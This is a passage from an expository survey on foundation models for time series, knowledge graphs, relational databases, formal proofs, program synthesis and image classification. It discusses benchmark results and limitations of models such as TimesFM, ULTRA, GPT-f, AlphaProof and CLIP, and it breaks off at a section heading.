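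Separating the two explanations would require pretraining the same network with and without page views. Das and colleagues ran a similar test with synthetic data. Removing it from TimesFM's training made almost no difference to forecasts of hourly electricity-transformer measurements, which resembled plenty of the remaining data, but made forecasts of 15-minute measurements noticeably worse. The network's design was the same in both cases, so training on more varied temporal patterns must have helped. This makes the familiarity explanation more plausible, though the evidence concerns the frequency of measurements rather than what they measure.

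Ebrahim and colleagues came closest to an independent check by testing TimesFM-3 on 7,200 artificial series. Its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given type of series, whereas every classical method had at least 2.2 times the best method's error on some type. The classical methods failed worst when they had only two seasonal cycles to learn from. With four or more cycles, ARIMA was 21–24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on series generated by a seasonal ARIMA process. The test series did not exist before the experiment, but TimesFM-3 had trained on synthetic series that may have resembled them, so its results here may also partly reflect familiarity.

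Ebrahim and colleagues also ran tests on 101 macroeconomic series from after the documented training data, and found that TimesFM-3 did about as well as the classical methods. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports that most pretrained models did no better than econometric methods at predicting how much market prices fluctuate, and that their known training data include little financial data. Both results would be expected if the models do best on kinds of data they were trained on, but economic and financial series are also hard to forecast by any method.

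Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi are therefore right that a later test date rules out memorised answers but does not make the kind of data new to the model. They have not shown how much of the advantage on page views comes from familiarity, and they call the finding an association. The film website's visitor counts probably behave much like page views, so a model that has learned how page views behave is useful to it. But the model's score on page views would be poor evidence for a hospital forecasting admissions.

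The website should also be careful with these models' prediction intervals. Averaged over the seven groups, Moirai-2.0's 80% intervals contained the true value only about 71% of the time, and the other pretrained models' intervals were also too narrow. Theta's intervals contained the true value about 89% of the time, so they were too wide, but this is safer for deciding how many servers to rent.

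## Knowledge graphs and relational databases

The film website could also store its information about films as a knowledge graph, a collection of facts that each have a head, a relation and a tail, such as (Agnès Varda, directed, Cléo from 5 to 7). The heads and tails are called entities, and each relation is an arrow from one entity to another. Most knowledge graphs are missing some facts, so the usual task is link prediction, in which a model receives a head and a relation and ranks every entity in the graph as a possible tail.

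Early methods learned a list of numbers for each entity and each relation, so they could not handle entities added later. Later methods could handle new entities, but only if the relations stayed the same. In the hardest version of the task, both the entities and the relation types are new. For example, a model trained on a graph about films might have to complete one about drugs, where what it learned about entities such as Varda and relations such as "directed" does not help.

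### How ULTRA works

Galkin, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced ULTRA in *Towards Foundation Models for Knowledge Graph Reasoning*. The model ignores names and uses only how relations connect through shared entities. Suppose a graph contains four facts: Ada authored Nightfall, Nightfall has the genre crime, Ada collaborated with Ben, and Ben has the genre crime. The query is (Ada, genre, ?).

ULTRA first builds a second graph in which the points are relations. It joins two relations if they have an entity in common, and it distinguishes four kinds of contact:

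| Shared entity | Its roles | Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Nightfall | tail of "authored", head of "genre" | tail-to-head |
| Ben | tail of "collaborated", head of "genre" | tail-to-head |
| Ada | head of "authored" and of "collaborated" | head-to-head |
| crime | tail of both "genre" facts | tail-to-tail |

The fourth kind, head-to-tail, is tail-to-head seen from the other side, as when one starts from "genre" and looks at "authored".

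Next, ULTRA computes a list of numbers for each relation relative to the query. It starts with all ones for "genre", the relation in the query, and all zeros for every other relation. In each round, it multiplies the numbers of a relation's neighbours by learned weights for the kind of contact, and a small learned layer combines the results. "Authored" and "collaborated" get their first non-zero numbers from their contact with "genre". A query about "authored" would give all three relations different numbers.

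The last step repeats this procedure on the original graph. Ada starts with the numbers for "genre" and the other entities start with zeros. The numbers spread along the facts, and "crime" receives them by two routes, through Nightfall and through Ben. If routes like these usually led to true answers in training, "crime" gets a high score. Zhu (2024), one of ULTRA's developers, explains in the thesis *Learning Representations for Reasoning* that the graph of relations turns new relations into new entities, which earlier methods could already handle.

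The model learns to score true facts above false ones. Training needs no human labels, because a program makes the false facts by replacing the head or tail entity of true ones.

In another graph, a laboratory developed a drug and has a partner laboratory, and both the drug and the partner target malaria. This graph matches Ada's arrow for arrow, so ULTRA gives "the laboratory targets malaria" the same score as "Ada's genre is crime". It would do so even with random weights, because the network has no access to names. This built-in invariance guarantees that renaming everything in a graph doesn't change the scores. Training only teaches the model which patterns of contact tend to go with a missing link.

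The invariance can also lead to wrong predictions. Suppose Ada owns a dog called Rex and is married to Ben, and Rex and Ben are both male. The pattern is the same again, so ULTRA would score "Ada is male" just as highly. A larger graph would usually contain other facts that distinguish the two cases, but ULTRA can't use the meaning of "married to" or "sex".

### How well it transfers

Galkin and colleagues pretrained ULTRA on three graphs, drawn from Freebase, WordNet and Wikidata, and tested it on 54 others. They measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer. If the correct answers to three queries come first, fourth and tenth, the score is (1 + 0.25 + 0.1)/3, or 0.45. For 40 of the graphs, they could compare ULTRA with the best published model trained on that graph:

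| Graphs | Best model trained on each graph | ULTRA, no further training | ULTRA, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 with new entities at test time | 0.342 | 0.435 | 0.443 |
| 13 with the same entities throughout | 0.348 | 0.312 | 0.379 |
| All 40 | 0.344 | 0.395 | 0.422 |

Much of ULTRA's lead over earlier models, 0.395 to 0.344, probably comes from a better network rather than from pretraining. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch on each of the 54 graphs, it averaged 0.393, compared with 0.366 for the pretrained model without further training and 0.408 after fine-tuning. It is still impressive that one set of weights came so close to 54 separately trained ones.

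Some of the test graphs were also variants of graphs used in pretraining, including sparser versions of the Freebase graph and smaller and larger versions of the Wikidata one. ULTRA can't recall a fact by name, but it may have trained on the same local patterns.

Some of the tests were also easy. *Towards Better Benchmark Datasets for Inductive Knowledge Graph Completion* (2024) tested Personalized PageRank, an untrained method that ranks entities by how often a random walk from the head entity reaches them. It was competitive on almost all the benchmarks with new entities, apparently because of how researchers had built the benchmarks. ULTRA's largest gains were on benchmarks of this type.

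### What such models cannot distinguish

Swapping "authored" with "collaborated" and Nightfall with Ben leaves the pattern of Ada's graph unchanged, so ULTRA must give the two relations identical numbers when the query is about "genre". *Flock* (Kim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with "like" and "dislike", which are opposites but can occupy matching positions in a graph. If both relations have the same numbers, a model can't distinguish someone who likes a film, as Ada does, from someone who dislikes it. Fine-tuning can't help, because the limitation is in the architecture.

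Kim, Huang and colleagues built 220 artificial problems of this kind, each with two candidate answers. ULTRA and two of its successors scored 50%, the same as guessing. Their own model, Flock, scored 100%. Flock takes random walks through the graph and labels entities and relations in the order it meets them. Any single run can treat "like" and "dislike" differently, but neither has an advantage on average.

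On real graphs, the benefit depends on the task. Without further training, Flock averaged 0.391 on the 54 graphs, against 0.366 for ULTRA. But TRIX, a 2024 model that failed the artificial problems, scored 0.390, so the ability to separate such relations can't explain much of Flock's lead over ULTRA. Flock had a larger advantage over TRIX in predicting which relation joins two given entities, scoring 11% higher.

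Another limitation of ULTRA is that it only records connections between two relations at a time. In *How Expressive are Knowledge Graph Foundation Models?*, Huang, Barceló and colleagues (2025) proved that adding patterns of three relations lets a model distinguish links that ULTRA can't. In their artificial tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 100% once the patterns were large enough. Across 51 real graphs, however, their model MOTIF scored 0.378 with patterns of up to three relations and 0.370 with pairs only, while ULTRA scored 0.374. The larger patterns also take more time and memory.

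Perhaps the most informative result is that the score fell to 0.082 when Huang and colleagues removed the contacts altogether. Almost all of the transfer therefore depends on the contacts. Huang and colleagues also point out that the invariance is a limitation on graphs that all use the same relations, because a network that can learn each relation individually can make distinctions there that ULTRA can't.

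Other successors widen the range of inputs. *HYPER* (2025) handles facts with more than two entities, though ULTRA generally does better on ordinary graphs. *Graphlets as Building Blocks for Structural Vocabulary in Knowledge Graph Foundation Models* (2026) builds the graph of relations from a larger set of small patterns. *SEMMA* (2025) reintroduces the text attached to relations, which could help with cases like "married to".

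### Databases of linked tables

Most organisations keep their records in relational databases, where rows in one table refer to rows in another. A film website might have tables of subscribers, films and ratings, and each row of the ratings table would contain a subscriber's number and a film's number. To predict whether a subscriber will cancel, a model may need that person's ratings as well as their row in the subscriber table, but TabPFN and similar models accept only one table.

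*Relational Transformer* (Ranjan, Hudovernik and colleagues, 2025) turns every cell into a token. The token combines the cell's value with a small language model's representation of a phrase such as "age of user", so the model, unlike ULTRA, can use column and table names. The researchers add a table for the task, in which each row gives a subscriber, a date and whether the subscriber cancelled in the following month. They hide the answer in one row, and the model predicts it, much as BERT predicts hidden words in text.

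The input holds up to 1,024 cells, which a program collects by following links from that row and leaving out anything dated later. Besides ordinary attention, which connects every cell to every other, the network has three restricted kinds:

- **Column attention** connects cells in the same column, so that the model can judge whether a value is high or low.
- **Feature attention** connects a cell to the rest of its row and to the rows it refers to, as from a rating to its film.
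- **Neighbour attention** works in the other direction, as from a subscriber to all their ratings.

The network can't distinguish two links to the same table, so in a table of sales it could not identify which user was the buyer and which was the seller.

Ranjan and colleagues used RelBench, a benchmark of seven databases on subjects such as online shopping, clinical trials and Formula 1. For each test, they pretrained a 22-million-parameter model on six of the databases, then applied it to the seventh without changing its weights. They call this zero-shot, but the input usually includes earlier answers for the same case, such as the fact that a subscriber did not cancel in March or April. They also used validation data from each target task to choose the best version of the model, so the task's labels had some influence on that choice.

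The table shows the average ROC-AUC on ten yes-or-no tasks, in percent.

| Method | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 |
| Gemma 3, a language model with 27 billion parameters | 64.6 |
| Average of the subject's own past answers | 66.7 |
| Relational Transformer, new database | 69.7 |
| Relational Transformer, new task on a familiar database | 71.9 |

Ranjan and colleagues describe a score of 69.7 as about 90% of what a fully trained model achieves. This comparison is flattering, because guessing would get about 65% of the fully trained model's score, and the average of past answers would get about 86%. They also write that their model is the only one to beat that average consistently, but it did so on only six of the ten tasks.

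Removing the subject's own past answers from the input lowered the score from 70.1 to 53.8, while removing other people's answers made no real difference. Shuffling the column and table names lowered the score by less than a point. The model therefore mostly transferred a good way of extrapolating from a person's history, which is useful for a website's long-standing subscribers but much less so for new ones.

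### Doing without relational pretraining

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *No Need to Train Your RDB Foundation Model*, skip pretraining on databases. Their system, RDBLearn, uses ordinary database queries to summarise each linked column separately. For each subscriber, it might compute the number of ratings, the average rating and the latest film's running time. It adds these as columns to the subscriber table and gives the expanded table to TabPFN or a similar model, along with labelled rows for other subscribers.

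Their argument for separate summaries is that an encoder with fixed weights must compress the data before it sees any labels, so it can't know which columns matter. Suppose the answer is a linear function of κ columns chosen at random from d, and the encoder compresses all d columns into r numbers, with r smaller than d. Xu and colleagues prove that the prediction will contain some error with a probability of at least

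1 − C(r, κ)/C(d, κ),

where C(n, κ) is the number of ways to choose κ things from n. With ten columns, two of them relevant, and an encoder that outputs five numbers, this is 1 − 10/45, or 78%. A model that sees all ten columns and enough labelled rows makes no error. The theorem doesn't establish how large the error is, however, and it could be tiny.

The experimental evidence is stronger. On eight RelBench tasks, RDBLearn averaged 74.8, close to the 75.3 of a network trained separately on each task. A random-weight encoder that mixes columns together averaged 70.0 when paired with the same kind of single-table model. The Relational Transformer averaged 69.7, even though its pretraining had included the target databases, and 65.8 when they were left out. The comparison favours RDBLearn because it receives labelled examples from across the database, while the Relational Transformer receives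 only the rows near its target.

Newer pretrained models do use examples from the whole database. In July 2026, Xu and Wipf compared several of them with an updated RDBLearn in *Parameter-Free Encoders Remain Viable for RDB Foundation Models*. On the same eight tasks, RDBLearn scored 75.0 and Prior Labs' TabPFN-REL scored 76.2. KumoRFM-2, a commercial model pretrained on relational data, scored 75.7 according to its developers and 74.8 in a partial rerun by others. RDBLearn beat every open model on all six of the study's groups of tasks and the closed models on four. Relational pretraining appears to bring little advantage on these benchmarks so far, but Xu and Wipf helped to develop RDBLearn, so an independent comparison would be useful.

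Xu and Wipf suggest that the Relational Transformer succeeds because related rows usually have the same label. They prove that no fixed encoder can exploit nearby labels in every database, but their proof uses cases where the answer depends on whether the number of nearby positive labels is odd or even, which is unlikely in real databases. The experiment with past answers is better evidence for their suggestion, though Ranjan and colleagues found that pretraining still helped somewhat when they removed those answers.

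### Does a foundation model have to be large?

ULTRA has 177,000 parameters, about a millionth as many as GPT-3. Galkin and colleagues found no significant improvement beyond 200,000 parameters, and performance levelled off after three pretraining graphs. Flock kept improving with more pretraining graphs, so the levelling off may be specific to ULTRA.

Fewer than three graphs may be enough for training. *Reification as a Transferable Vocabulary* (2026) describes an ordinary graph network trained for 30 minutes on a single graph of 4,245 facts, rewritten so that relations became points too. It averaged 0.430 on 25 benchmarks, which equalled ULTRA's score in the researchers' rerun but was slightly below ULTRA's published results. The network's design still matters, because the one in *Neural Message Passing on Structural Interaction Graphs for Fully-Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also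 accepts any graph but mostly does worse than ULTRA.

Size alone doesn't disqualify ULTRA as a foundation model under the 2021 definition, because the word "generally" qualifies scale as well as self-supervision. The requirement for broad data is stricter. Three training graphs barely meet it, and one graph of 4,245 facts does not, although the model trained on that single graph transfers about as well. ULTRA is adaptable in that it accepts any knowledge graph, but it was built for one kind of task, so it is closer to a general-purpose algorithm with some learned parts than to what the Stanford group had in mind. Galkin and colleagues are suitably cautious and call it a step towards foundation models.

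If a language model handles a dialect badly, its developer can add text in that dialect to the training data. But more training data won't teach ULTRA to separate "like" from "dislike" when they occupy matching positions in a graph, so its developers would have to change the network.

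## Formal proofs and computer programs

A model like ULTRA chooses its answer from the entities already in a graph. Someone writing a proof has no such list, because the next step may be a formula or construction that appears nowhere in the problem. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a triangle whose sides AB and AC are equal. To prove that the angles at B and C are equal, one can draw the line that bisects the angle at A and compare the two halves. But one could draw any number of other lines and circles instead, and each would open up further options. In Go, by contrast, a player never has more than 361 moves to choose from.

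The 2021 report predicted that foundation models would help because they can generate steps of any form, whereas earlier systems often had to pick from a fixed list of known theorems. It also suggested that search strategies might transfer between fields. For example, planning the synthesis of a drug and proving a statement in logic both involve working back from a goal to known starting points. A model trained on images as well as text might also connect the words "isosceles triangle" with the shape. The main obstacles were that examples of expert reasoning were scarce and that the models of the time predicted the next small step without an overall plan.

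### Proposing and checking

Lean is a language in which people can write mathematics precisely enough for a program to check every step. This is a complete Lean proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P":

```
example : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro P Q h
  exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line is the statement, where P might be "the film is long" and Q "the film is dull". The second line assumes that both are true and calls this assumption h, so that the remaining goal is Q ∧ P. The third line builds the goal from the second half of h, which gives Q, and the first half, which gives P. Suppose a model proposed this last line instead:

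```
  exact ⟨h.1, h.2⟩
```

Lean would reject it, because h.1 proves P and the goal needs a proof of Q in that position.

A theorem-proving model receives the current goal as text and writes a step. If Lean returns an error, the search program discards the step. Otherwise Lean returns the remaining goals, and the model proposes a step for one of them. This continues until no goals are left or the computing budget runs out. Each finished proof then supplies new training examples, which pair a goal with a step that worked.

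Single proposals can be very unreliable. *Thor* (2022) found that 28.2% of a language model's steps advanced the proof when they used no earlier facts, but only 1.9% did when the model had to select some. A mathematical library contains too many facts for a model to memorise or take as input. Many attempts can make up for a low success rate, as they did for the base models in the reinforcement learning experiments. They may all still fail on a hard goal, but failed attempts use only computing time and cannot end up in the finished proof.

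### What pretraining added to GPT-f

In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) applied this method at OpenAI with a model called GPT-f. They used Metamath, which is older and simpler than Lean. Metamath's main library has about 38,000 proofs, with three million steps in total. They held back about 1,000 theorems for validation and another 1,000 for a final test.

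Every step in Metamath applies an earlier theorem by substituting formulas for its variables. To prove that 3 + 2 = 5, one can use the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. The goal fixes A as 3 + 2 and C as 5, but B could be anything. Choosing 4 + 1 works because 4 + 1 = 5 is the definition of 5, which leaves only 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 to prove. A language model is useful here because it can suggest a B that isn't in the goal.

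GPT-f proposed 32 steps for each goal. The search program then moved to the open goal reached by the most probable sequence of steps, repeating this up to 128 times per attempt. The table shows the share of validation theorems that the 700-million-parameter version proved as Polu and Sutskever added successive improvements.

| Version | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Trained only on Metamath and similar artificial proofs | 31.6% |
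| Pretrained on web text first | 39.6% |
| Also pretrained on mathematics and code | 42.6% |
| Retrained twice on its own proof searches | 47.2% |
| Given 32 longer attempts per theorem instead of four | 56.5% |

Pretraining raised GPT-f's success rate by 11 percentage points, with most of the gain coming from ordinary web text, and extra search raised it by about nine. These figures understate the importance of search and checking because even the first version used both. On the final test, GPT-f proved 56.2% of the theorems, compared with 21.2% for the best earlier system.

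Size helped mainly in combination with pretraining, which widened the 700-million-parameter model's lead over the 160-million-parameter one from 2.6 to 7.8 points. Even with pretraining, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better than the one with 700 million. Polu and Sutskever suspect that much of what transfers is shallow and concerns syntax. They take the better results from pretraining on mathematics and code, compared with code alone, as a sign that some of it goes deeper. This is weak evidence, because the difference for the 700-million-parameter model was one percentage point, or about ten theorems.

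Most of the gain from retraining came from learning to judge goals. After each round of searches, Polu and Sutskever trained the model to predict which of the goals it had encountered could be proved, and used its predictions to guide the next search. Training only on the successful proofs added 0.6 points in two rounds, while both kinds of training together added 4.7.

The test theorems came from the same library as the training proofs, and Metamath's proofs are also on public web pages, so the pretraining text may have included some of them in another format. Copying can't explain all of GPT-f's results, because it also found 23 proofs that were shorter than the library's own, and the library's maintainers accepted them. *MiniF2F* (2021) tested a Metamath version of GPT-f on competition mathematics, where it solved only 1.3% of the problems with one attempt at each and 1.6% with eight.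 *MiniF2F* attributes this to the length of Metamath proofs, which need many small steps even for simple exercises, so the low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model had learned only the kinds of proof found in the library.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof relied much more on reinforcement learning. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining a network with three billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then fine-tuning it on 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's main library.

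To get more problems, AlphaProof's developers had a version of Google's Gemini language model translate about a million of them from ordinary language into Lean. It wrote many versions of each, 80 million in all. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and trained on its successes. Experts checked the translations of 50 olympiad problems and found 60% of them correct, but AlphaProof could still learn from a mistranslated problem by proving or disproving it. The translations largely solved the shortage of data, but the process required much more computing. Fine-tuning on human proofs took about 10 days on one of Google's TPU chips, while translation took 100,000 chip-days and reinforcement learning 80,000.

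The next table shows how many past problems AlphaProof solved from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), leaving out geometry, and from the Putnam competition for American undergraduates.

| Average computing time per problem, on one chip | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 days, with further training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 days, with further training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

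For the last two rows, Gemini produced hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trained on these and the original problem. The gain of about 15 points compared with 12 hours of search therefore comes from additional training.

Search could not have replaced the main reinforcement learning either. The final version solved about 30% of the IMO problems with 300 search steps, and earlier versions did not reach that level even with far more steps. But the learning curves begin with a model that was already pretrained and fine-tuned, so they don't measure what pretraining contributed.

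At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. The problems were new, which rules out contamination. People translated them into Lean. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini generated hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. Each solution took two to three days. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and the combined score of 28 out of 42 was one point short of a gold medal.

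AlphaProof failed both combinatorics problems. On past IMO problems, it eventually solved 76% in number theory but only 20% in combinatorics. Gemini also translated combinatorics problems worst, so poorer practice problems may partly explain the gap. AlphaProof reads only the text of Lean's goals, so its success does not come from the link between words and shapes that the 2021 report presented as promising.

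### Two very large proofs

By 2026, teams of AI agents were writing proofs with millions of lines. In two of these projects, the agents' task was to turn a published proof into Lean code. One project dealt with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The other dealt with the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Mathematicians use groups to describe symmetry. For example, the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a finite group.

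| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|
| Project run by | Anthropic | Axiom Math |
| Published argument | A simplified version of Wiles's proof | About 15,000 pages in over 500 articles |
| Time | 11 days | 24 days |
| Lean code | 13 million lines | 43.1 million lines |
| Human share | Occasional instructions from one researcher | Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents |
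| Errors reported in the published argument | None | Many minor ones and 34 noteworthy deviations |

For Fermat, Anthropic used dozens of copies of a general-purpose version of its Claude model, which wrote about six billion tokens. The human instructions were brief, such as a request to finish one theorem soon. Several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that stores every statement in a graph showing which results depend on which. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory behind the platform, people and agents can work on different parts of such a graph in parallel. This suggests that even a capable model needed a good way of organising the work, although there was no controlled comparison.

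Most of the overall plan came from people. The agents followed the structure of Wiles's argument, but they had to break it down into 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year grant to formalise the same theorem. He told The Next Web (*The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*) that he learned nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about formalisation.

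People played a larger part in the classification. Axiom's staff gave the agents an initial blueprint, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 human contributors. The work was still remarkably fast. Formalising a single part of this proof, the Feit–Thompson theorem, once took 15 people six years (韩, 2026, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*). According to the same article, FormaTheoria, an earlier AI-assisted project at Tsinghua University, formalised that theorem and three others in about seven months, passing doubtful cases to people.

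Most of the errors that Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports were misprints, mistakes in tables or missing assumptions. The most serious one affected the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. According to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), John Walter's 1986 proof relied on a claim that fails for a group called PSL₂(49). The repair needed a new theorem, which Axiom proved with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, using ideas Solomon had published in 1976. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Human readers had missed the mistake for forty years, whereas they caught the gap in Wiles's first version within months.

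### What a checked proof covers

Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, which may not be the statement its readers have in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives this example:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because the natural numbers ℕ in Lean include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

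Anthropic avoided this problem by using a program to confirm that its statement matched the one already in Mathlib, which experts check carefully. Axiom's statement was harder to check because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them for groups that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. In November 2026, Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is the proof, because a wrong definition would probably have made the classification false and therefore impossible to prove.

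It also matters which theorem the code states. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

### Programs and tests

Bommasani and colleagues list program synthesis, in which a model writes code from a description, as another search through unlimited possibilities. The loop is similar, but tests usually replace the proof checker. A model writes several programs, a computer runs them, and the developer keeps those that pass or uses them for further training.

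Tests give a weaker guarantee because they cover only some inputs. Suppose the film website needs a program that finds the median of a list of ratings, and the tests check that 2, 3, 5 gives 3 and that 1, 4, 4 gives 4. A program that returns the middle item without sorting the list passes both tests, because both lists are already in order, but for 5, 1, 3 it returns 1 instead of 3.

Tests that let some wrong programs pass are a bigger problem when correct programs are rare. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which one is correct and each wrong one has a 1% chance of passing the tests. About ten wrong programs will pass along with the correct one, so a program picked at random from those that passed would be correct only about one time in eleven. An exact checker would accept only the correct program, however many wrong ones the model wrote. Training on programs that pass the tests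 is also risky because it rewards the wrong ones as much as the correct ones.

Programs can have exact checkers too. Hubert and colleagues mention CompCert, a C compiler verified with a proof assistant. For the website, someone would have to describe in a formal language what the median of every possible list is, then prove that the program computes it. A mistake in that description would do the same damage as allowing zero in Fermat's theorem. Most programs have no such description, so tests remain the usual check.

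### Training on meaningless symbols

Pretraining a model on meaningless symbols is an extreme test of the hope that reasoning skills transfer between fields. *LIME* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) did this with three artificial tasks. A program makes up a random string, such as A\*A+B=C, as a rule. It also makes up substitutions, such as a for A, b for B and d+e for C. Applying them to the rule gives the result, a\*a+b=d+e. In each task, the model sees two of these three items and has to write the third. The program chooses new symbols for every example, so the model can't learn anything about a particular symbol.

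They then trained the model on IsarStep, a task in which it must fill in a missing intermediate statement in a human-written proof.

| Pretraining task | Correct answers on IsarStep |
|---|---|
| None | 20.4% |
| Write the rule | 23.9% |
| Write the result | 24.7% |
| Write the substitutions | 26.7% |
| A mixture of all three | 26.9% |

On a similar task with Lean, the score rose from 15.5% to 29.8%. The pretraining took two hours on one graphics processor. Before training on the real task, Wu and colleagues discarded the parts of the network that were tied to particular symbols, so the benefit must have come from the layers in between. These had probably learned something general about matching and replacing pieces of text. That would fit the good result for writing substitutions, since applying a theorem to a new case requires both.

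These scores count only answers identical to the one in the original proof, so a different answer that also works is marked wrong. The model in the first row had no pretraining, so the comparison doesn't show what such tasks would add to a model already pretrained on text and code. The effect may extend beyond mathematics. Wu and colleagues cite work by Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky, who found that training models on music or artificial sequences later helped them with natural language.

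GPT-f offers some evidence about models that have already trained on text, although its artificial data consisted of real arithmetic and algebra. Polu and Sutskever used a program to generate proofs that made up about 1% of the Metamath training data. The pretrained 700-million-parameter model proved 42.6% of the validation theorems when trained with these proofs and 40.3% without them. The effect was far larger on problems like those in the generated proofs. With 100 generated proofs of nine-digit additions in its training data, the model's success rate on new additions was 76%, compared with 12% when it had no generated proofs. When Polu and Sutskever raised the share of generated proofs to 5%, performance on the library's theorems got worse.

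## Image models tested on new kinds of images

GPT-f's abilities depended on particular training data. Researchers have studied the extent of this dependence more closely in image models, because they can remove particular pictures from the data, retrain the model and see what it gets wrong. Most of this work concerns CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021.

### How CLIP works

CLIP learned from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. The model compares the lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. According to OpenAI's *CLIP*, the model was trained to pick out the text that belongs to an image from 32,768 randomly chosen pieces of text.

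Suppose there are only three captions, and a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.30 with "Our dog on the beach", 0.20 with "An old church in Lisbon" and 0.15 with "Ramen for lunch". The model multiplies these numbers by a learned factor, say 20, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The loss is −ln 0.84, or 0.17. Training lowers the loss by raising the first similarity and reducing the other two. Training also includes the reverse task, finding the right image for each caption.

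The film website could then use CLIP to sort the pictures its readers upload. The site would write a label for each category, such as "a film poster" or "a photo of a cinema", and give each picture the label that CLIP scores as most similar to it. This is a zero-shot use, though in computer vision the term used to mean recognising categories of object that were missing from the training data, and CLIP's training data probably included many film posters.

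### Measuring robustness

The usual test of an image classifier is ImageNet, which has 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories. ImageNetV2 is a later attempt to collect new test photographs in the same way, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings of the same categories. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, compares it with ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet's labels. The two were equally accurate on ImageNet, but CLIP was about 6 percentage points better on ImageNetV2 and 35 points better on the sketches:

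| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 76.2% | 70.1% | 60.2% |
| ResNet-101 | about 76% | about 64% | about 25% |

Bommasani and colleagues give the same differences but mistakenly say that CLIP was compared with the smaller ResNet-50. The mistake is understandable, because OpenAI also advertised that CLIP matched ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet.

Comparing two models on shifted images is harder when their ordinary accuracy differs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that drops from 80% to 75% and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted images, but only because it started so much higher. They therefore defined effective robustness as

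ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(acc₁) is the shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with the same acc₁. To find β, they plotted 78 ordinary ImageNet models and fitted a line, after rescaling both axes. For ImageNetV2 the fit was almost perfect.

Most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, so an ordinary model that matched CLIP's 76.2% on ImageNet should score about 64.2%. CLIP scored 70.1%, an effective robustness of 5.9 points, which was high for the time. Taori and colleagues had tested 204 models, many of them designed to be robust, and found that only training on more varied data helped with several kinds of natural shift, and the gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories gained 2.1 points, and one trained on 300 million images at Google lost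 0.23.

The 2021 Stanford report uses "effective robustness" more loosely, to mean the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy. For CLIP on ImageNetV2, that gap is 6.1 points, which happens to be close to its effective robustness in the stricter sense (ρ). On the sketches, however, the gap is 16 points, while ρ is about 35 if ResNet-101 is typical of ordinary models. A robust model also has a small gap but a large ρ.

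Neither measure compares the networks entirely fairly. ResNet-101 was trained on photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's test photographs, which gave it an advantage over CLIP on ImageNet. OpenAI found that fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's features with ImageNet's labels raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by almost 10 percentage points but did not improve its average accuracy on seven other datasets. Some of CLIP's effective robustness may therefore come from an ImageNet score that understates how well it recognises objects.

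CLIP also did poorly on satellite images from the EuroSAT and RESISC45 collections. It was only slightly better than guessing at two tasks that people find easy, counting objects and judging how far away the nearest car was.

### Captions, training method or data?

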